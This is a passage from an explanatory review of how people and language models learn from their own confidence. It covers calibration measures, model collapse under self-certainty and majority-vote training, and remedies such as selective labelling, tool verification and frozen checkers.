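People face something like Ding's shared push. In the experiment by Zylberberg, Wolpert and Shadlen, an expectation of rightward motion could affect every trial of a block, but the participants seemed to discount it before learning from their confidence. Majority voting has no such correction, so if a model tends to answer 0 whatever the question, that tendency counts as agreement on every question.

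People might still pursue confidence in ways that these experiments could not detect. If confidence is pleasant, as the experiment with melodies suggests, they might choose easy questions or avoid anyone likely to disagree with them. In most of the experiments, the researchers chose the questions. Rouault and colleagues let people choose between tasks, but paid them for accuracy. In a closer human test, people would practise on questions they chose themselves, without feedback or payment for accuracy, and researchers would check whether they moved towards questions that made them feel sure.

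## Do language models know when they are right?

In the dot-counting experiment, people whose confidence better distinguished their correct answers from their errors were more likely to find the useful cues. If learning from confidence depends on the same ability in language models, a model's confidence has to help predict which of its answers are wrong. How well it seems to do this depends partly on how researchers measure it.

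### Three ways to read a model's confidence

Researchers can measure a model's confidence from its token probabilities, the agreement among its sampled answers, or the confidence it states when asked. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) tested token probabilities in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On 5,000 trivia questions, a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher average log-probability per token than a randomly chosen wrong one 76% to 85% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% expected by chance.

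The most accurate of the four models, Gemma-2, had the least informative confidence. An earlier version of the paper reported that the ranking by accuracy was exactly the reverse of the ranking by confidence, but this pattern disappeared after a correction to the marking. The automatic marker had missed 53% of one model's correct answers because it did not recognise a right answer inside a longer sentence. After the correction, one model fell from first place to third. Small differences between models in studies like this may therefore come from the marking.

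A model's stated confidence is often less reliable than other signals of whether its answer is right. *The First Token Knows* (2026) compared several signals in three models of similar size on two sets of factual questions. In five of the six comparisons, the best signal was the model's confidence in the first token of its answer, which did slightly better than sampling ten answers and checking whether they agreed. Stated confidence ranked a correct answer above a wrong one only 70% of the time.

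On harder questions, all three signals are weak. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini on 50 questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence, and 0.19 for the probability the model gave that its answer was true. With only 50 questions, these differences could easily be due to chance. On AIME problems, which the model nearly always got wrong, it gave a readable confidence rating in only 3 of 50 cases, and those ratings averaged 0.92. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that the measuring method can change which signal looks better, even for the same answers.

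A model's stated confidence also leaves out information that its other self-ratings contain. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 tasks and then rate their confidence, effort, ability and four other qualities from 1 to 10. Ratings of effort or ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did. On average, the best rating beat confidence by 7 to 10 percentage points on the measure Cacioli used. This margin somewhat overstates the advantage because the researchers picked the best of the seven ratings after seeing the results.

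### Are people better at it?

Raw figures like these partly measure how easy the questions were. When Servajean and Servajean compared nine combinations of model and task, the uncorrected measure of sensitivity had a correlation of 0.9 with performance. Metacognitive efficiency, which corrects for performance, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. In the dot-counting experiment, it averaged 0.97 among the people who identified all the cues and 0.76 among the rest. Because the tasks were so different, this comparison shows only that the models were not obviously outside the human range.

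Few studies measure efficiency in people and models on the same tasks. One that does, *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements*, found that GPT-4 was more accurate than people, but people had higher and more stable sensitivity and efficiency. People's confidence also followed changes in their accuracy more closely. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the result may not apply to current models.

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* reaches a more favourable conclusion from five studies, in which models judged their accuracy about as well as people did. But the models did not consistently adjust their judgments after experience with a task. People need this kind of adjustment to form confidence prediction errors. Self-confidence training uses the group average instead.

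Comparing people with the models in the training experiments is also technically difficult, because meta-d′ requires a choice between two kinds of stimulus, such as left and right, and most training questions are open-ended. Some researchers treat "right" and "wrong" as the two stimuli instead. Cacioli points out that the ratio's numerator and denominator then come from the same table of confidence and correctness, so the result is close to 1 however good the model's confidence is. Cacioli made this mistake in an earlier version of the paper, then replaced the ratio with a measure of how much confidence reduces uncertainty about correctness.

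### A shared sense of difficulty

A model could predict its own errors fairly well just by noticing which questions are hard for everyone. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested whether models know anything more specific about themselves. They asked 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could solve each question, and had them answer yes or no before trying it. The questions came from six tests covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming.

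Moran and Whiting then compared the models in pairs. If models know their own abilities, one that expects to solve a question should be more likely to succeed than one that does not. When both expect the same result, the comparison provides no evidence of self-knowledge. They summarised each pair with Kendall's tau, which is 0 if differences in confidence are unrelated to differences in performance and 1 if they match perfectly. The average was 0.037 on general knowledge and 0.025 on one set of competition mathematics problems.

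Even these small values came mostly from differences in overall ability. A strong model that always predicts success and a weak one that always predicts failure would score well as a pair, even though neither model's predictions vary by question. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every test but one. Claude's predictions fit Gemini's results about as well as Claude's own.

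The exception was MATH, a large set of competition problems, where the average was 0.072 and the relationship held among equally accurate models. The relationship came almost entirely from pairs in which developers had trained only one of the two models to reason at length. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it first and then reported how it had gone. In pairs where both models or neither could do this, differences in confidence were not reliably informative.

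In a second experiment, the researchers asked one model the same question 20 times and used the share of yes answers as its confidence. The average prediction of all the models predicted that model's success better than its own confidence did in six of seven cases. For example, on general knowledge, the average ranked a question Claude 3 Haiku solved above one it failed 75% of the time, compared with 62% for the model's own predictions.

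This is good evidence that stated predictions mostly reflect general difficulty, but a yes-or-no answer is a crude measure. Moran and Whiting found more information in the models' explanations. They built a simple program that counted words such as "maybe" and "wait" in the text a model wrote while making its prediction. On legal questions, the program ranked a question that a version of Gemini Flash solved above one it failed 79% of the time, while the model's own predictions were no better than chance. The program had to be trained with correct answers to link the words to success or failure.

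### Hard questions or bad answers?

These findings have limited direct bearing on self-confidence training. The training computes its rewards from finished answers, so it has the same advantage the reasoning models gained by solving the problem first. A model's knowledge also does not need to be specific to that model, as long as it separates right answers from wrong ones.

But a sense of difficulty can't help this training, because it compares answers to the same question. An invented example shows how misleading the usual measure can be. A model answers an easy question ten times and gets nine right, then answers a hard question ten times and gets one right. It is always more confident on the easy question than on the hard one, but within each question it is slightly more confident when it is wrong.

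Pairing each of the ten correct answers with each of the ten wrong ones gives 100 pairs. In 81 of them, the correct answer is to the easy question and the wrong one is to the hard question, so the correct answer has the higher confidence. The model scores 81%, about as well as the models in Cacioli's study. But training would compare only answers to the same question, and every comparison would favour the wrong answer.

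A more relevant test is to generate several answers to each question and pick the one with the highest confidence. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues, 2025) did this with ten answers per question, measuring confidence as the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, averaged over the final answer. The chosen answers were more accurate than the model's ordinary ones in six of eight comparisons. For a version of Qwen2.5-7B, this method raised accuracy from 53.7% to 58.5% on school mathematics problems but lowered it from 79.4% to 77.8% on simpler arithmetic.

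Token confidence therefore contains a little information about which answer to a given question is right. Majority voting also usually helps identify the right answer.

### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Models might do better if someone taught them how accurate they are. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic before answering them. Accuracy here means the probability a model gives to the correct option, so a model that gives it 70% should predict 0.70.

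Before training, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.04. After training, it was 0.73, even though the researchers tested the models on topics that were not in the training data.

The two figures come from different ways of measuring confidence. Before training, the models wrote their predictions as numbers. Afterwards, a small added component called a probe calculated the predictions from the models' internal activity. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the change in method, because that activity may already have contained information that the written predictions did not reflect. The researchers could not have used an untrained probe for the first measurement, because its results would have been arbitrary. But they could have fitted a probe to the unchanged models, which would have shown how much the rest of the training added.

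Yax and colleagues then asked what the trained predictions were based on. One possibility was accuracy itself. Another was output consistency, which measures how far a model concentrates its probability on one option:

output consistency = 1 − entropy of the option probabilities / ln(number of options)

Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 97% and each of the three other options 1%. Its output consistency is 0.88, whichever option is correct. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the answer is A, but only 0.01 if the answer is B. A prediction of accuracy based on consistency would be far too high if the answer is B.

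The trained models often made this error. On medical questions, the predictions for Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). They were much too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, the predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

The difference seems to depend on how familiar the questions were. The arithmetic test used calculations similar to those in training, whereas the medical test included new fields such as ophthalmology. Models trained on arithmetic also relied on consistency when the researchers tested them on science or medicine. Across more than 38,000 test questions, predictions shifted from tracking accuracy towards tracking consistency as the questions became less like the training data (r = 0.49).

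This limits what such training could add to learning without feedback. Consistency carries over to new subjects, but self-confidence training already rewards something close to it, and consistency can't reveal an error that a model makes every time. The models learned to recognise such errors only on questions similar to ones the researchers had supplied correct answers for.

Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect its confident errors on its own, because a false belief and a true one can produce the same internal signal. They cite a 2021 experiment by Caziot and Mamassian in which people's confidence in what they saw also depended more on how consistent their answers were than on how accurate they were. People show the same weakness when they answer Koriat's misleading questions.

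### Rewards for honest confidence

Ordinary training rewards a model for correct answers but not for reporting its uncertainty accurately. Moran and Whiting point out that admitting doubt gets no more reward than a confident wrong answer, so a confident guess can only help. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports severe overconfidence after such training and argues that rewarding whole answers makes it unavoidable. If a model trained on its own confidence becomes overconfident, the lack of an answer key is therefore not necessarily the cause.

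In 2025, Damani and colleagues proposed a method called RLCR, which adds a penalty for inaccurate confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes the reward as correctness combined with a Brier term, the squared gap between stated confidence and the result:

reward = correctness − (stated confidence − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows the penalty for a model that is right 60% of the time.

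| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

The average penalty is smallest when the model's stated confidence equals its probability of being right, p. That penalty is p × (1 − p), so the average reward is p − p × (1 − p) = p², which rises as the model is right more often.

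The method needs an answer key because the formula compares the model's confidence with whether its answer is correct. If a developer used the majority answer instead, a model that gave the same wrong answer every time would get the highest reward by reporting 100% confidence.

Even with an answer key, the method can be hard to apply. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* describes several attempts to train Qwen3-14B on trivia questions with a reward of this kind. In the longest run, of 437 steps, average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. The researchers had done little to tune these runs and say only that calibration did not emerge easily. One possible reason is that all 32 answers to a question came with about the same stated confidence, which would have left no better confidence level for training to reinforce.

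In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models for a different kind of honesty, in which a model's stated confidence matches the agreement among its own answers. If nine of ten samples agree, the model should state 90% confidence, even if the shared answer is wrong.

That goal needs no answer key, but the full method does because it also rewards correct answers and confidence that matches actual accuracy. Without those rewards, a model could learn to match its own opinions at the expense of accuracy.

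The metacognitive feedback comes from a further question. After writing a response with a confidence score for each sentence, the model predicts what share of those scores match its sampled answers. The software compares the prediction with the actual share:

quality of self-judgment = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If the model predicts 0.8 and the actual share is 0.6, the quality of its prediction is 0.96. When a response is more faithful than the group average, the software multiplies the faithfulness part of that response's adjusted score by 1 plus this quality, or 1.96 in this case. Training therefore strengthens faithful responses most when the model also judged them accurately.

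The researchers trained on 2,000 questions and tested on ten tasks. The first two columns of results show faithfulness, from 0 to 1. The last two show the Brier score, which measures how far confidence is from the truth, so lower is better.

| Training | Faithfulness, Llama-3.1-8B | Faithfulness, Qwen3-8B | Brier score, Llama-3.1-8B | Brier score, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
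| Same rewards, no metacognitive feedback | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| With metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

The feedback made both models report their own uncertainty more faithfully. It brought Qwen's confidence closer to the truth but left Llama's further from it than the same training without feedback did. A model can therefore learn to report its uncertainty more faithfully without getting better at judging whether it is right.

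### What happens to confidence during self-confidence training?

Van Niekerk and colleagues provide the clearest measurements of calibration before and after training. They cite the experiment with symbols and scratch cards as a human precedent for their method. They ranked each model's answers by confidence and trained the model to prefer the more confident ones. One version used reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, and the other trained directly on the rankings. The table shows calibration error, which is the average gap, in percentage points, between confidence and accuracy.

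| Model and test | Before | After reinforcement learning | After direct training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, simple arithmetic | 20.8 | 18.4 | 25.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, school mathematics | 42.9 | 41.9 | 38.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, simple arithmetic | 7.4 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, school mathematics | 12.2 | 12.5 | 17.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, easy science | 16.1 | 5.1 | 18.8 |

Reinforcement learning improved calibration in three of five cases and barely changed it in the other two, while direct training made it worse in four of the five. A frozen copy of the model produced the rankings, so the rising confidence of the model being trained could not affect them. This may have prevented the runaway certainty seen in longer training.

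An overconfident model's calibration also improves if its accuracy rises while its confidence stays the same. On school mathematics, Qwen's accuracy rose by five points after reinforcement learning, but its calibration error fell by only one point, so its confidence probably rose as well.

No study seems to have measured metacognitive sensitivity in the same model before and after self-confidence training, and none seems to have applied meta-d′ to such training. This gap matters because sensitivity is the property that predicted learning in people. The closest evidence comes from comparisons of models trained on self-certainty with models trained on correct answers, and two of these comparisons have conflicting results.

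Zhao and colleagues found that self-certainty separated right from wrong answers on MATH-500 better after training on self-certainty than after training on correct answers. A difference in accuracy is unlikely to explain this, since both kinds of training produced similar scores on that test in the paper's main comparison.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues found the opposite in programming in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026). They trained a small reasoning model with four certainty rewards. After 105 steps, its confidence had risen for both correct and incorrect programs, and distinguished between them less well than the confidence of the model trained on correct answers.

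Timing could explain the disagreement. By step 100, the models that Jin and colleagues trained on certainty were already collapsing, and their answers had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049. Their accuracy was also falling, which by itself lowers uncorrected sensitivity. Confidence might become more informative early in training and less informative later, but testing this would require measuring it repeatedly during a single run.

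In the worst cases, a model stops giving correct answers, so we can't measure whether its confidence distinguishes them from errors. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) describes training runs with Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in which self-certainty kept rising while accuracy on MATH fell to zero.

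## How much outside feedback is needed, and when?

When a model becomes more certain while its accuracy falls to zero, only external feedback can reveal the problem. Such feedback takes money and effort to collect, so it is useful to know the minimum needed. That minimum depends partly on whether the learner uses the feedback, and people use less of it when they feel sure.

### Confident people look for less correction

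In *Confidence Regulates Feedback Processing During Human Probabilistic Learning*, Ben Yehuda, Murphy and colleagues ran three experiments and analysed data from 25 people in each. On each trial, participants saw one of two everyday objects and had to learn which required a left mouse click and which a right. After 16 trials they got a new pair. After each answer they saw a smiling or displeased face as feedback, which they knew was misleading a quarter of the time.

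Accuracy levelled off at well over 90%, and confidence levelled off about four trials later. During those trials, the researchers could see how people reacted to feedback when their accuracy was nearly constant but their confidence was still growing. In the first two experiments, a displeased face after a correct answer lowered people's confidence less as they became surer (p = 0.03 and p = 0.008).

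The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts the opposite. The more firmly a person expects a smile, the larger the prediction error when she doesn't get one, so her confidence should fall further. Bayes' rule fits better, because it allows for the chance that the face is wrong:

new confidence = old confidence × 0.25 / [old confidence × 0.25 + (1 − old confidence) × 0.75]

The faces were right 75% of the time, so a displeased face should reduce a confidence of 80% to 57%, but a confidence of 95% only to 86%. People learned as if the faces were right only 60% of the time, in which case a confidence of 95% would fall only to 93%. They also trusted the faces less as their confidence grew.

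In the second experiment, EEG showed that feedback produced a weaker P300, a brain signal researchers link to attention, when people had been more confident (p < 0.001). Another signal, which depends on whether feedback is good or bad, had no clear relationship with confidence.

In the third experiment, people gained three points for a correct answer, lost three for a wrong one, and lost two each time they chose to see the face that gave feedback. People whose confidence levelled off later kept choosing feedback for longer (r = 0.52). How long they kept choosing it was almost unrelated to when their accuracy levelled off (r = 0.09), although the difference between the two correlations was only just significant on a one-tailed test. After declining feedback twice in a row, people chose it again on only 3% of trials.

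Ben Yehuda and colleagues regard no longer seeking feedback once confident as a sensible way to save effort. It was sensible in their task because nearly everyone had learned the right rule. But a person who became sure of the wrong rule would also stop seeking feedback, and would then have no way to discover her mistake.

### Evidence that arrives after a confident choice

People may also make poor use of evidence they did not ask for. In *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues (2020) had people judge the direction of moving dots and rate their confidence. Before giving a final answer, participants saw a second set of dots that always moved in the same direction as the first, so anyone who had made a mistake had a chance to correct it.

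The researchers also displayed the dots in a way that raised confidence slightly without changing accuracy, the kind of test the *eLife* reviewers had wanted for perceptual learning. Among 28 people, those whose confidence rose more also became less likely to change their minds (r = −0.69).

Another 25 people did the task during magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise the brain activity that accompanied choosing left or right, and used it to follow the response to the second set of dots. After a confident choice, the response to confirming evidence was stronger, and the response to contrary evidence largely disappeared.

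*Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex* found that contrary evidence had less influence on people's later judgements, but found no sign that they encoded it less precisely.

People do not always ignore contrary evidence. *How disconfirmatory evidence shapes confidence in decision-making* (Boldt, Sun and Desender, 2025) reanalysed data from 176 people who judged the average colour of eight shapes. When they rated their confidence, they gave too much weight to shapes that contradicted their choice. Because those shapes were part of the original display, the result is compatible with a bias against evidence that comes later.

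Such a bias could even be useful if confidence is a good guide to accuracy. In the simulations by Rollwage and Fleming (2021), in *Confirmation bias is adaptive when coupled with efficient metacognition*, a learner makes a choice, receives more evidence and then decides again. At the strongest setting, her confidence determines how much the new evidence counts:

weight of confirming evidence = 1 + 2 × (confidence − 0.5)

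weight of contrary evidence = 1 − 2 × (confidence − 0.5)

At a confidence of 0.6, the weights are 1.2 and 0.8, so she is still fairly open to correction. At 0.9, they are 1.8 and 0.2.

When a learner always favoured confirming evidence, however low its confidence, its final accuracy fell from about 85% to 77% as the bias increased. When the bias depended on confidence, the result depended on the learner's metacognitive efficiency. The biased learner did about as well as an unbiased one at an efficiency of 1, better above 1 and worse below it.

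Many people probably fall below 1, as the less successful learners in the experiment with dots and useful cues did on average. The advantage above 1 arose in those simulations because confidence drew on information that had played no part in the first choice and that the unbiased learner never used. If she had added this information to her other evidence, she might have done better still.

### Why confident mistakes can be easy to correct

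Research on factual questions seems to show the opposite. When people learn the right answer after a mistake, they are more likely to remember it if they were confident in their wrong answer. Psychologists call this the hypercorrection effect and have found it in children, young adults and, to a lesser extent, older adults.

Metcalfe and Eich (2019), in *Memory and truth*, tested whether it also happens when the feedback is false. Columbia University students typed answers to general-knowledge questions and rated their confidence. After each answer, they saw a word in red for two seconds and had to remember it. Later they had to recall the red word and, in a separate test, give the true answer.

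The fourth experiment, with 40 students and 128 questions, gives the clearest results. The table shows how strongly initial confidence was linked to memory for the red word. A value of 0 means no link, and 1 means that students always had better memory for the words that followed their more confident answers.

| Student's first answer | Red word | Link with confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | True answer | 0.32 |
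| Wrong | False answer | 0.12 |
| Right | False answer | −0.17 |

Excluding the few trials on which the false answer was the student's own mistake raises the second value to 0.21. Students who had been confidently wrong therefore remembered a new answer well whether or not it was true. Students who had been confidently right tended to resist a false answer, so they seem to have had some knowledge that helped them judge it. But false feedback still harmed students who had been right at first. When asked for the true answer at the end, they got 87% correct after a false red word and 95% after a true one.

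Confidence can have opposite effects in these experiments because each used a different kind of feedback. The displeased face was often misleading, so a confident person had good reason to doubt it. The second set of dots was ambiguous, and participants had to weigh it against a choice they had already made. The red word gave students a specific answer, which they had to learn whatever they thought of it.

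The effect lasted longer when students could trust the feedback. In the first experiment, nobody told them whether a red word was true, and the link with confidence had almost disappeared by the final test (0.08). In the second, they were told immediately, and the link remained (0.25). Familiarity may also contribute to the effect, since people tend to be more confident about subjects they know, and new facts about those subjects are easier to remember.

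Together, these findings suggest that people correct confident mistakes well if they see a clear answer they trust, but are unlikely to look for one. A teacher who waits for students to ask will therefore miss many of the mistakes that are easiest to correct.

### What feedback repairs

Feedback may improve some parts of performance and leave others unchanged. In *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, Haddara and Rahnev (2022) recruited 443 people online to judge whether a grid contained more Xs or more Os. About half found out after each of 330 trials whether they had been right.

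| Measure | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to tell the grids apart (d′) | 1.79 | 1.80 |
| Metacognitive sensitivity (meta-d′) | 1.23 | 1.33 |
| Spread of individual biases towards X or O | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Correlation between a person's ability and average confidence | 0.27 | 0.006 |

The differences in the first two rows were not significant. Both groups became more accurate at about the same rate, which is further evidence that people can improve at perceptual tasks without feedback. In a second experiment, 60 people practised for seven days, and feedback had not improved either kind of sensitivity even after 3,500 trials.

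Feedback reduced people's habit of favouring one answer (p = 0.035) and brought their average confidence closer to their ability (p = 0.008). Haddara and Rahnev conclude that feedback helps people adjust their strategy but does not directly improve their perception. They measured confidence by comparing people with each other, so their results can't show whether a whole group was overconfident.

The benefits did not carry over to a similar task with red and blue circles and no feedback, where the two groups had equally large biases.

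A general preference for X resembles the shared push in Ding's theory of collapse, in which a model drifts towards giving the same answer to every problem. If the comparison holds, a little external feedback might prevent the worst failures of training a model on its own confidence, even if it did not make that confidence more informative. This inference comes from a simple visual task, so it would have to be tested separately in models.

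### Early or late?

The smaller bias in the X and O task was already detectable after 30 trials. Changing a false rule takes longer. In the experiment with artificial objects, many people still relied on the wrong feature after three blocks of feedback.

Feedback is probably most useful before a learner has settled on an answer. The studies of motor skills and foreign speech sounds both suggest this.

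Early feedback can be hard to undo. In *Initial Expectations and Confidence Affect the Formation of Novel Self-Beliefs*, Schröder, Czekalla and colleagues (2025) gave 99 people invented scores for estimating quantities such as building heights and animal weights. In one category, most scores were better than the person expected, and in another, most were worse. In a second session within a day of the first, the researchers secretly swapped the categories. People resisted changing their beliefs about their abilities, even though they had formed them from only 20 trials per category. They had grown more confident in these beliefs as they learned.

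People may defend beliefs about their own abilities more strongly than beliefs about dots or objects. Few experiments have changed the timing of feedback while keeping the amount the same. The best timing is unsettled even for ordinary study. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* (Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues, 2023) reviews research on learning through tests and lists it as an open question.

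### Buying a few true answers for a model

Developers face a similar problem when they can get correct answers to only some of their training questions. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) first tested whether wrong majority votes cause collapse. Models trained on all their own majority votes improved, then declined sharply. When the researchers left out every question the majority vote got wrong, training remained stable.

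This is strong evidence that wrong votes cause the damage in long runs, even though accuracy sometimes improved in short runs despite wrong labels. But the remedy is impractical because finding all the wrong votes requires knowing all the answers. The researchers therefore asked which answers would be most worth obtaining.

Their measure compares the adjusted scores that a set of answers would get from the vote with the scores it would get from the true answer:

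value of a label = √[sum over the answers of (score from the true answer − score from the vote)²]

Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gives 12 five times, 15 twice and 9 once. Majority voting rewards 12. The value of obtaining the true answer depends on what it turns out to be.

| True answer | Value of the label |
|---|---|
| 12, the majority answer | 0 |
| 15, given twice | 5.3 |
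| 9, given once | 4.9 |
| An answer the model never gave | 2.8 |

A label adds nothing if the vote was already right. It helps most when the model sometimes finds the right answer but the vote leads training to penalize it. If the model never finds the right answer, the label can only stop training from rewarding a wrong one.

A developer can't calculate this value before buying the label, so Wang, Lu and colleagues built a method called CARE to predict it. CARE uses two small classifiers, which take in the model's internal activity, the lengths of its answers and the spread of votes. The first estimates whether the vote is right, and CARE keeps the votes that seem most reliable. The second estimates how valuable a true label would be for each remaining question. CARE buys the labels with the highest estimated value and discards the other questions. The purchased labels also help train the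 classifiers.

The researchers trained three Qwen3 models on competition problems and tested them on six other sets of mathematics problems. The table shows average accuracy.

| Training labels | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Votes, plus true labels for a random 20% | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
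| CARE, with true labels for 20% | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| True labels for all questions | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

With a fifth of the labels, CARE closed between 55% and 88% of the gap between voting and full supervision. The smallest model needed 40% of the labels to match full supervision. The training set had about 17,000 problems, so a fifth is still roughly 3,400 labels in each of the two training passes.

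Getting the same number of labels for randomly chosen questions hardly helped, because the model still learned from wrong votes on the other questions. Models did better when they learned only from these labels and ignored the votes. Part of CARE's success therefore comes from discarding questions. In the best setting for the middle-sized model, CARE used the vote for 25% of questions, got labels for 20%, and discarded the other 55%.

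In the closest human parallel, an experiment in which people paid for feedback, participants asked for it when they felt unsure. A similar rule, choosing questions by how widely the answers were spread, did little for the models. The largest model averaged 36.9%, barely above voting alone. This rule would miss questions on which the model consistently gives the same wrong answer, although labels for those questions could be very valuable. The hypercorrection effect also suggests that confident mistakes are worth correcting, although it concerns memory for an answer rather than the choice of questions.

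Wang, Lu and colleagues took their approach from active learning, a branch of machine learning that studies which examples to label. Their review of related work does not mention human experiments, and neither do the reviews in the papers on the three remedies below, so the parallels are inferences.

### Withholding reward when agreement is weak

Another remedy, from *What If Consensus Lies?*, doesn't require true answers. It rewards the most popular answer only if that answer has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the next one by more than 12.5 percentage points. In the earlier example, where a model gave a wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 35% of the time, the wrong answer would no longer earn a reward because it leads by only 5 points. A wrong answer with 60% of the votes would still be rewarded.

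The method also penalises answers that look wrong, meaning those that received less than 12.5% of the votes and that the model wrote with at least its average uncertainty for that question. In a test with Qwen2.5-3B, nearly all the answers the method singled out were wrong.

With 32 answers per question, the method raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five tests from 41.6% under ordinary voting to 49.3%. Most of this gain came from Minerva, where ordinary voting became unstable and reached only 14.5%, compared with 41.6% for the method. On the other four tests, the average gain was about 2.8 points, nearly all of it from AIME 2025.

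Withholding rewards was not enough by itself. For Qwen2.5-3B on AIME 2025, ordinary voting scored 2.6% and the full method 8.4%, but a version without the penalties scored 1.2%. These scores are low and the test has only 30 questions, though the version without penalties also did worse than voting on another competition test. Too much caution can also do harm. On Minerva, the same model's answers were so scattered that it often received no reward, and it finished about two points below ordinary voting.

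Like learning from confidence prediction errors, the full method weakens doubtful answers. Neither method can detect a mistake that the learner makes consistently and confidently, as people do when they place Toronto farther north than Venice.

### Checking answers with tools

Running code can supply information that a vote can't. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026), a language model verifies each answer by turning the reasoning behind it into a short Python program, running the program and comparing the result with the answer. An answer that matches the result counts for more than one vote.

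Suppose again that a model answers 12 five times and 15 twice. If a verified answer counts as four votes, and both 15s pass verification but none of the 12s do, then 15 wins by eight votes to five, and the reward now goes to the minority answer.

This raised average accuracy on three mathematics tests by 1.5 to 2.9 points compared with ordinary voting, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. The largest relative improvement was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B went from 15.8% to 20.8%. On MATH-500, the same model gained 0.2 points on the easiest questions and 2.0 on the hardest. Many of the gains are smaller than the variation between runs, so their consistent direction is stronger evidence than any single figure.

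Like a finch's stored song, the Python interpreter does not change with practice. But it checks only the calculations the verifier gives it. If the model misinterprets a question and the verifier copies its equation, the program will correctly solve the wrong problem. The method also suits only tasks that a program can check. Liao and colleagues extended it to logic puzzles, but it would be much harder to apply to an essay or a medical diagnosis.

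### A separate checker

A developer could instead use a limited set of correct answers to train a checker before the model starts learning from itself. In *TRUER*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a second language model to judge solutions, focusing on cases where the majority was wrong or a minority was right. They then froze the checker so it could not change along with the model it was checking.

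The checker gives the most popular answer a score from 0 to 9 and accepts it at 5 or above. Otherwise, it considers the second most popular answer. If it accepts neither, no answer is rewarded. In one case, this turned a correct minority answer into the majority answer, while ordinary voting kept the wrong one. On other questions, the checker kept rejecting both answers and the model stayed wrong.

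Shen and colleagues developed the checker using 130 questions with known answers, and the model then learned from 370 others. When they applied both kinds of reward to the same 92,160 answers, the checker reduced the number of wrong answers that earned a reward by 73.1%. It also denied rewards to more correct answers, so total reward errors fell by only 34%, from 5,100 to 3,365.

Accuracy improved in all nine combinations of model, checker and test, but sometimes only slightly. On one competition test, a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 56.1% after ordinary voting, 57.1% with a checker of its own size and 59.4% with a checker of 4 billion parameters. The smaller checker raised the share of correct rewards from 75% to 86%, but accuracy rose by only one percentage point.

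This remedy most resembles how a finch learns, because the outside help comes early and the standard then stays fixed. It works only as well as that standard. In one comparison, the checker accepted 52% of the wrong answers before its special training and still accepted 18% afterwards.

### Can true answers rescue a collapsed model?

Liao and colleagues argue that a collapsed model is harder to correct because its own votes keep confirming the same mistake. True answers would break that cycle, but with the usual training method, the model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong, so true answers help only while it still sometimes finds the right one.

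The earlier sharpening example shows how quickly the opportunity can disappear. The last column gives the chance that at least one of eight answers is right.

| Stage of training on votes | Probability of the right answer | Chance of finding it in eight tries |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 35% | 97% |
| After round 1 | 21% | 85% |
| After round 2 | 10% | 57% |
| After round 3 | 4% | 28% |

Recovery should be possible as long as the right answer still appears. A single correct answer among eight gets an adjusted score of +2.65, so training strengthens it considerably. But by the third round, nearly three in four of the labels the developer pays for would be useless unless she draws more answers.

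This is a reason to supply true answers early, as the human experiments also suggest. A developer who had waited too long could train the model to imitate complete worked solutions. This training does not require the model to find the right answer first, so it could in principle restore an answer that the model had stopped giving.
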